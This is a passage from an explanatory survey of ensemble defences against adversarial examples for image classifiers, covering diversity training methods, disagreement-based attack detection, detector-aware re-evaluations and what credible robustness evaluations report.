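Ordinary training does little to make branches differ. If the branches share no weights and the total loss is the sum of their individual losses, changing one branch does not affect the others' losses. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, note that training such branches together is equivalent to training them separately. Once two branches confidently label a training photo of a cat "cat", both have a loss near zero on it, however they would label an altered copy. The loss neither rewards nor penalises disagreement away from the training images, so the branches' answers there depend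 on what the data and architecture lead them to learn, which is often similar across branches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, mapped the predictions of three ordinarily trained networks around a test image and found that all three were vulnerable in the same attack direction.

### Rewarding disagreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, added a term to the loss that penalises agreement on images with random noise. Their loss is

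J = J_e + λJ_a

J_e is the usual classification loss on the clean image x with label y, averaged over the N branches:

J_e = −(1/N) Σₙ ln(probability that branch n gives y on x)

J_a measures agreement on a noisy copy x̃, made by adding to every input value a random number drawn uniformly between −η and η. For each pair of branches, one multiplies their probabilities for each class and adds up the products. J_a is the average over all pairs:

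J_a = average over pairs n, m of Σₖ pₙₖ(x̃) · pₘₖ(x̃)

If two branches both give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, their agreement is 0.82. If one branch reverses its probabilities, their agreement falls to 0.18. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and disagreement on noisy ones. The penalty on agreement applies even when both branches label the noisy image correctly.

Training can also lower J_a without making the branches differ. With ten classes, two branches that both assign every class a probability of 0.1 have an agreement of only 0.1, although their predictions are identical. The mutual information that Anumasa and colleagues rewarded on blurred images avoids this problem because it is zero for identical predictions.

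To detect attacks, the system has each branch rank the classes from most to least likely, starting at 0. It then adds up each class's ranks across the branches, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. If three of five branches rank "cat" first and two rank it second, the total for "cat" is 2, so the score is at most 2 despite the three-to-two split. The score rises only when the dissenting branches rank the leading class far down. The system rejects an image if the score exceeds a threshold τ, which was 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10, and otherwise answers with the class that has the highest total probability.

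Bagnall and colleagues trained five small networks for each dataset, with η = 0.18 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The table gives their results. All the attacks are white-box except the last, whose attacker does not know about the defence. None of the attacks tries to lower the disagreement score. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows the share of all images that the system accepted and misclassified.

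| Images | MNIST: rejected | CIFAR-10: rejected | CIFAR-10: average ℓ2 change | CIFAR-10: accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% | 0 | 15% |
| Harmless random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% | 0.6 | 10% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.7% | 48.8% | 1.0 | 50% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 42.6% | 0.03 | 35% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97.7% | 68.1% | 2.3 | 30% |
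| Carlini and Wagner's attack, unaware of the defence | 3.4% | 6.4% | 1.3 | 47% |

FGSM is the easiest attack for this system to detect, partly because it changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, much as strong noise would. Bagnall and colleagues also chose η partly by how well the system detected FGSM, so its success on FGSM is weak evidence of how well it detects other attacks.

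The images in the last row differed from the originals by twice as much as the noisy images did, yet the system rejected only 6.4% of them, hardly more than the share of clean images it rejected. Training on noise had therefore made the branches sensitive to noise-like changes, but not to every departure from the training data. When Bagnall and colleagues set a very large target margin for this attack, accuracy fell to 9.6% and the system detected only 7.0% of the images.

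They also tried a detector-aware version of the iterative attack, which raised J_e and J_a together. In the attack's most successful setting on CIFAR-10, the system rejected 27% of the images instead of 49%. But it classified more of the accepted images correctly, so about half of all the images were again accepted and misclassified. All these tests concern attack detection, not vulnerability prediction.

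### Different wrong answers

Pang and colleagues wanted the branches to agree on the correct class but differ in how they distribute the remaining probability. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), removes the correct class from each branch's list of probabilities and rescales the rest to a vector of length 1. Diversity is the squared volume spanned by these vectors. For two branches, this is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the correct class is "cat", and one branch gives "dog" 0.2 and "ship" 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36. If one branch put all its remaining probability on "dog" and the other on "ship", the diversity would be 1.

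The training loss subtracts two rewards:

ADP loss = sum of the branches' losses − α · H(p̄) − β · ln(diversity)

The entropy term H(p̄) is necessary because, as Pang and colleagues prove, the best solution without it gives the correct class a probability of 1 in every branch, which leaves no probability for the wrong classes. When both terms are used with three branches and ten classes, the ideal solution divides the nine wrong classes into three groups, one for each branch.

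This changes what a disagreement score means. At α = 2, the setting used in the experiments, the ideal solution gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59 in every branch. Each branch puts the remaining 0.41 on different classes from the others, so the mutual information is 0.41 × ln 3 ≈ 0.45 nats. A clean, correctly classified image would therefore have a high score by design, even though every branch gives it the same label. Real networks only approximate this solution, but a threshold set on an ordinary ensemble would not carry over.

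On CIFAR-10, ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02 left an ordinary ensemble with 6.6% accuracy and an ADP ensemble with 30.4%. Pang and colleagues also used the diversity of the wrong-class probabilities to detect stronger attacks, and considered this effective. But Yang and colleagues, citing a later evaluation, describe ensembles trained this way as "still highly non-robust".

### Different gradients

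Because one perturbation can fool several branches if their gradients point the same way, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained branches to have different gradients. For each training image, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of branches' loss gradients and added this penalty, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

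GAL = ln Σ exp(cosine similarity), summed over all pairs

The exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs extra weight. With three branches, pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0 give a GAL of 1.50, while three cosines of 0.3, which have the same average, give 1.40. Kariyappa and Qureshi had to replace the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, with units that keep a small slope there. With ReLU, many gradient entries were zero, which made the penalty less effective.

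GAL was designed to defend against black-box attacks and tested with perturbations built on a separate ensemble. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, the strongest of five such attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.03 left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At a budget of 0.09, the GAL ensemble had only 11.7% accuracy.

GAL does not require the branches' predictions to differ on clean images, since branches with gradients at right angles can still agree. It therefore probably makes disagreement more useful for detecting attacks that change only some branches' predictions, but not for predicting which clean images are vulnerable.

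Another problem is that GAL controls the gradients only at the training images. If the gradients change direction quickly as the image changes, they can align a short distance away, where an iterative attack can exploit them. *TRS* (2021) therefore encourages both different gradients and smoothness, which *LOTOS* (2024) describes as limiting how fast the gradients change with the input. Against three kinds of transferred attack, TRS ensembles were more robust than the other ensembles tested.

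### Different learned weaknesses

Yang and colleagues argued that neither different outputs nor different gradients at the original image reliably separate the branches' vulnerabilities. DVERGE finds those vulnerabilities directly. Take a photo of a car, x_s, and a photo of a dog, x. For branch i, the method searches for

x′ = the image within ε of x_s whose features in branch i are closest to those of x

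DVERGE takes the features from one hidden layer, chosen at random for each pass through the training data. x′ still looks like the car to a person, but branch i tends to classify it as a dog. DVERGE then trains every other branch to label x′ "car", and repeats this for each branch in turn, so every branch learns to resist the patterns that fool the others.

Unlike adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks on itself, DVERGE lets each branch keep its own fragile patterns as long as the other branches do not share them. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks within the ensemble with little loss of accuracy on clean images. An attack on one branch should then leave the others' predictions unchanged, which raises disagreement. But each branch remains easy to fool, and an attacker who can see them all can combine several perturbations.

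*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later tested groups of three CIFAR-10 networks trained with ADP, TRS and DVERGE, and confirmed that none of the networks was robust by itself. It also tested systems that answer with one randomly chosen network from the group. An attack called ARC lowered the accuracy of these systems more than APGD did, and the difference was large for TRS and DVERGE. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

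More recent methods often add adversarial training. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some train against attacks on various publicly available models. Others save time by using faster but weaker attacks and by making the networks' internal representations differ.

### The BORT loss and random routing

BORT, the defence with four branches and one shared layer, also combines adversarial training with a penalty on similar features. When training a new branch k, Huang and colleagues compare its features after the first block of layers with those of every earlier branch, on an attacked image x′:

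L_BO = average over earlier branches j of |cosine similarity between the features of j and k|

The full loss is the sum of this term, the classification loss on the clean image, and a term that keeps the predictions on the clean and attacked images close. With the largest networks, Huang and colleagues report 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100. At the time, the best results they knew of without extra training data were 60.07% and 32.43%.

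Most of the gain came from using four branches and sending each input to one of them at random. With the smallest networks, one branch reached 51.5%, and four branches without the branch-orthogonal loss reached 64.9%. Adding the loss raised this only to 65.8%.

The random choice also makes the reported accuracy unreliable. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, and a single large branch was less accurate under AutoAttack (54.1%) than under PGD (55.7%). But with four branches, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.3%) than under PGD (60.4%). Huang and colleagues explain that each step of an attack may target a different branch, which leads to poor perturbations. They expected the network to be very vulnerable if the branches were chosen in a differentiable way.

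BORT's transfer results show that even a simple attack with no access to the model does better than AutoAttack. The four branches averaged 57.3% accuracy against PGD perturbations built on a completely separate network, which is the accuracy one would expect from random routing. This is well below the 65.8% reported for AutoAttack.

### Sending disputed images to specialists

Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, built a system that responds to disagreement by passing the image to a second group of networks trained on such cases, rather than rejecting it.

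The first layer is a committee of 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Eight are ordinary networks of two different designs. Four were trained on weakly attacked images where any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker, and four on images pushed towards a particular wrong class. The gate computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the 16 predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the divergence is below a threshold, the committee classifies the image. Otherwise the image goes to four specialists, which were trained on images that the committee had rejected. The first threshold is set so that the committee is about 95% accurate on the validation images it accepts. A second threshold determines which of the specialists' answers are accepted.

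The committee detected attacks much better with the added members. At a threshold that accepted 90% of clean images, the eight ordinary networks accepted 66% of strongly attacked images and classified 18% of those correctly. The full committee accepted 22% and classified 50% of those correctly. However, the attacks targeted the eight ordinary networks. Jung and Lau also note that they changed the committee's size and training together, so the result does not show which change mattered.

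On a mixture of clean, weakly attacked and strongly attacked images, the gated system was 86.8% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the committee alone and 78.4% for a plain average of all 20 networks. The specialists had trained on the same kinds of attack. The next table compares this result with three further tests, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Test images | Accuracy, all | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted | Accuracy, not accepted |
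|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clean and attacked | 86.8% | 76.0% | 94.6% | 62% |
| Attack on the gated system, any wrong class | 63.0% | 67.8% | 63.3% | 62% |
| Attack on the gated system, chosen wrong class | 48.8% | 88.5% | 44.0% | 86% |
| AutoAttack built on another network | 86.1% | 62.0% | 97.4% | 68% |

Disagreement identified unreliable answers in the first and last rows but was almost uninformative in the second. In the third row the relationship was reversed, and the system was much more accurate on the images it did not accept than on those it accepted. A likely reason is that an attack aimed at one class makes the branches agree on that class when it succeeds and leaves them disagreeing when it only partly succeeds.

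The gated system still kept far more accuracy than the plain average, which fell to 24% and 29% under attacks aimed at it, but the attacks were not equivalent. The attack on the gated system chose a route from the original image and followed that layer's gradients throughout, even if the altered image would have taken the other route. Jung and Lau say that this is neither a real black-box attack nor a fully adaptive one, and that it does not certify worst-case robustness. They tested only two layers on CIFAR-10, so they don't know whether more would help. They also warn that agreement does not prove an answer correct, so they check the accepted images against labels.

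### The cost of added disagreement

A branch trained to respond differently to unusual images often does so even when the images are harmless. Bagnall and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system rejected 39.2% of images with random noise of at most 5 steps out of 255, although it would have classified 76.9% of them correctly. If one clean image in ten had such noise, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 4.6% to about 8%. Including noisy images when setting the threshold would raise it and reduce these false alarms, but the system would also catch fewer attacks.

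Jung and Lau's committee has the same problem. On images with the mildest of five levels of corruption, such as slight blur, it was 90.7% accurate but rejected 35% of them. Judging from the reported accuracies, it had labeled about three-quarters of the rejected images correctly. The disagreement score barely distinguished mildly corrupted images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. The test used only the committee, so it does not show how well the specialists, which trained on attacked images, would handle harmless corruption.

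Accuracy on clean images can also fall. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, average single branch | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| ADP, combined prediction | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| GAL, five ResNet-20 networks | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| GAL, five networks with four convolutional layers each | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| Jung and Lau, eight specialists added to the committee | 94.1% | 94.0% |

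ADP made each branch worse but the combined prediction slightly better, because the branches' mistakes overlapped less. GAL did not improve the combined prediction. Bagnall and colleagues suggest using the disagreeing branches only to detect attacks and taking the answer from a separate, stronger classifier. This would avoid the loss of accuracy on accepted images, but the false alarms would remain and the system would have to run another network.

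## How the signal holds up against attacks aimed at it

The high detection rates in published tests mostly come from attacks that ignore the disagreement score. An attacker who knows about the score can look for an input change that flips the combined prediction while keeping the branches in agreement. This is mainly a problem for attack detection. Vulnerability prediction uses scores computed before any attack, so a stronger attack changes which inputs count as attackable but not their scores.

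### Why agreement does not guarantee a correct answer

The disagreement score is a function of the input, just like the combined prediction, so an attacker who can change one can usually change the other. If the detector raises an alarm above a threshold τ, the distance that matters is

d_evade(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the prediction on x + δ differs from the prediction on x and the score of x + δ is at most τ

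The distance d_evade(x) is never smaller than d(x), because the attacker has to meet an extra condition. The detector protects an input at budget ε only if d(x) ≤ ε < d_evade(x). Ordinary training does nothing to separate the two distances.

Fooling both branches can take only a slightly larger change than fooling their average, even when the branches are very different. Suppose two linear branches have gradients at right angles, each with a norm of 1, and margins of 2 and 0.5. The smallest change that brings the average margin to zero has a length of 1.77 and leaves the branches with margins of 0.75 and −0.75, so they disagree. A change of length 2.06, only 17% longer, brings both margins to zero, and going slightly further makes both branches give the wrong class. If both margins had been 1, the smallest change that flips the average would also have flipped both branches.

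A high AUROC does not rule out that another attack could evade the signal, because it is measured only on the images that one particular attack produced. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that detection is easier than robust classification. Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that one could turn a detector that withstands fully informed attackers into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, conclude from this that claims of reliable detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

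### The re-evaluations of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods, including the dropout variance that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. They first used their own attack in a form not designed to evade the detector, and dropout variance caught 75% of the resulting images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from their first attack designed to evade it, but only because that attack was flawed. A revised version fooled the defence 98% of the time.

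Carlini and Wagner also tested the density measure from the same paper. In that paper's tests, this attack usually lowered an image's density. On a different network, they found that the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) re-tested two systems that rely on disagreement more directly. The first, by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, is an ensemble of specialists. For the ten MNIST digits, it has one network that covers all the classes and 20 that each cover only some, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. The system's confidence is the share of voting networks that chose the winning class, and low confidence signals an attack. He and colleagues got every image they tried misclassified with the highest possible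 confidence, because all the relevant networks voted for the wrong class. They did not test the CIFAR-10 version, because its confidence was low even on clean images.

The second system, feature squeezing, runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Its score is the largest ℓ1 distance between any two of the three predictions. Its designers reported 99.7% accuracy at separating clean images from FGSM and JSMA attacks. Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean ones, so the predictions agreed more on attacked images than on clean ones.

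The table shows the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations. The rows are not directly comparable because some attacks targeted a chosen class and others targeted any wrong class.

| System | Without the defence | Detector-aware attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 |
| Dropout variance, CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |
| Specialist ensemble, MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 | 1.8 |
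| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 2.8 |

All the defences made the attacker change the image more. On MNIST, a change of length 3.68 equals turning about 14 black pixels white, and Carlini and Wagner thought people might begin to notice such changes. On CIFAR-10, they judged the change of 1.1 imperceptible, and it is smaller than the 1.74 that results from shifting every value by 8/255. They still considered dropout the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken.

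### Bayesian networks and larger ensembles

Feng and colleagues later tested whether better ways of producing varied predictions would help. They used Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. They obtained these settings in four ways, ranging from dropout to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard. Detection failed on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the attack targeted only accuracy. Their rejection rule used the entropy of the averaged prediction, so this is not a clean test of mutual information.

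Feng and colleagues examined the code behind earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks, including Smith and Gal's claim about mutual information. They attribute the favourable results to implementation errors and found no evidence of robustness after correcting them. This weakens Smith and Gal's already modest detection result. Feng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit a detector by altering ordinary images so that the system rejects them.

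Adding more networks to an ensemble did not stop attacks from lowering its accuracy. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied a defence with up to 72 networks, each trained on images transformed in a different way. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips and rotations, attacking a single network with PGD lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. With irreversible transformations, such as compression, accuracy was about 50%, and the number of networks made little difference.

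Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, describe most ensemble defences as vulnerable to attacks designed for them. They had more success with ensembles in which each class has its own string of bits and the networks predict the bits instead of the class.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The best-known recent claim comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Their defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and attaches a classifier to many of its layers. It relies on their finding that an attack on the final output leaves many earlier layers' predictions intact. The defence combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits any one layer's influence, rather than flagging images on which the layers disagree.

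CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers. It then takes the median for each class, or the value at another fixed rank. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (5, 4), (3, 2) and (0, 20), where an attack has changed the third layer's output. Averaging gives 2.7 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the third layer alone is enough to make the answer "dog". In CrossMax, the first subtraction gives (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and the second changes nothing because the highest value for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer stays "cat".

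Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. This was comparable with the best defences on CIFAR-10 and about 5 points better than the best on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They trained it with the released code, which gives somewhat weaker networks than the best ones in the original paper, and attacked 100 images from each dataset.

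| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original claim | about 72% | about 48% |
| No attack, released code | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, released code | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Strongest attacks designed for the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack gave a misleading result because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial images. The random noise made the loss change erratically from one point to the next, and CrossMax made the gradients even less useful. Most of AutoAttack's methods follow gradients, so they often failed on images that could be attacked.

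A simple check would have revealed the problem. It runs the original attack on a version of the classifier modified so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its perturbations reached up to 160/255, far above the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in several stages, and the code applied the limit relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort's preliminary test of a stronger version of the defence gave more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The defence therefore seems to provide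 some robustness, but much less than the 48% first claimed.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the network, such as "road" for a house. Two images are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

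### Tests from 2026

More recent work often includes a detector-aware attack from the start. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, pair a fixed classifier with a second network, the verifier, and train the verifier on attacks designed to fool both. The score is a simple measure of disagreement:

score = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful detector-aware attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 went undetected when the threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and the AUROC was 0.79. Two kinds of attack not used to train the verifier gave almost the same result. With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 instead, 96% went undetected. This budget allows a longer perturbation than 8/255 does, so the two tests differ in more than the norm. An ablation showed that most of the benefit came from training the verifier on detector-aware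 attacks.

*AdROD* (2026) reports a more favourable result for object detection in self-driving cars, where an attacker uses a printed patch to hide an object. The system generates an ensemble of detectors and can use their disagreement as a signal. When the attacker put a lot of weight on reducing disagreement, the patch became worse at hiding the object, even from an undefended detector. Kalita and Singh found a similar trade-off for their consistency score. AdROD's developers ran this test themselves, and the history of "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a reason to wait for independent results.

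### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can still be useful even if it can be broken. If an attack needs an ℓ2 change of 1.1 to evade dropout, instead of 0.2 without it, dropout protects that image from an attacker limited to a change of 0.5, but not from one limited to 2. However, 1.1 is only the smallest change that one attack found, and the true minimum may be lower. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed an average change of 0.95 to fool the network on copies with fewer colours, but only 0.60 to evade the whole feature-squeezing detector, which includes such a copy. The 0.95 was therefore probably well above the true minimum.

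Another reply is that many real attackers lack full access to the system. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its robustness claim to attacks built on another network and treats attackers who know the defence as an open problem. Limiting the claim this way is reasonable, but hiding a network's weights may not help much. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew that the system used dropout variance but had to train a substitute network on different data. On MNIST, 90% of the attacks still worked, and a 15% larger perturbation raised this to 98%. None of these studies measures how much access real attackers have.

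### Proving that two networks share no error

Formal verification avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it can prove that no successful attack exists within a given budget. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, use it to choose networks that rarely fail together. They start from agreement points, which are images that all the networks label the same way. For each pair of networks and each agreement point, they ask a verifier, here a program that reasons about the network's equations, the following question:

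Is there an image within ε of this one that both networks label differently from the agreed label?

The verifier either finds a mutual error, meaning an altered image within the budget that both networks mislabel, or proves that none exists. The two wrong labels need not match. If there is no mutual error, at least one network keeps the agreed label on each altered image within the budget. Any attack that fools one network therefore makes their labels differ, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would catch every such attack on the original image.

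The mutual error score of a pair is the share of its agreement points that have a mutual error nearby. A network's uniqueness score is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members. For example, if a network has 200 agreement points with each of four other members, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 of those points have a mutual error nearby, its mutual error scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and its uniqueness score is 0.875. The method repeatedly swaps a member with low uniqueness for a spare network that would score higher.

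Amir and colleagues trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, and built ensembles of five. In one MNIST ensemble, the two weakest members had uniqueness scores of about 88% at a budget of 0.02. Replacing either one with a more distinctive network made the ensemble more robust on 200 random test images, while its ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Adding a less distinctive network to another ensemble made that ensemble less robust.

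In this experiment, label disagreement on the clean image could not have shown which agreement points were at risk, because it is zero at all of them by definition. The verifier found mutual errors in 49,978 of 108,000 queries across both datasets and six budgets. The strongest of three gradient-based attacks found only 27,703, so a test that relied on it would have made the networks look much more independent than they were.

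The main limitation is scale, as each network had only 30 hidden units. Checking a pair of MNIST networks typically took a few seconds, but 35% of the queries about a full ensemble of five were still unfinished after 24 hours. The proofs also apply only to the images the researchers checked, and the 200 MNIST agreement points were all images of the digit zero.

### What a credible evaluation must report

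Standard tests are useful for comparison but are not enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist from 2019 that calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several different kinds of attack, and evidence that each attack has converged. AutoAttack meets part of this list with four attacks and fixed settings, but it does not adapt itself to a new defence. For a disagreement score, the re-evaluations suggest that a report should include:

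- the results of a strong attack aimed at the score itself, together with evidence that the attack works on a classifier known to be vulnerable;
- the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, with 1% as the level that Carlini and Wagner recommend;
- the size of the final perturbations, measured against the original images by a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues did after finding their error;
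- results for more than one norm and for datasets harder than MNIST;
- the results of simpler scores, such as confidence, under attacks aimed at them in the same way, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far report;
- the code, so that others can repeat the test.

An evaluation also has to report the attack's success rate alongside the detection rate. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 images, flips 300 predictions, and evades the detector on 200 of them. The attacker has beaten the system on 20% of all attempts, but the detector has missed 67% of the successful attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 57% is likewise the share of successful attacks that the detector missed, so it does not mean that an attacker would beat the system on 57% of images. Kalita and Singh's detector-aware test is even harder to interpret because its detection rate includes failed attacks.
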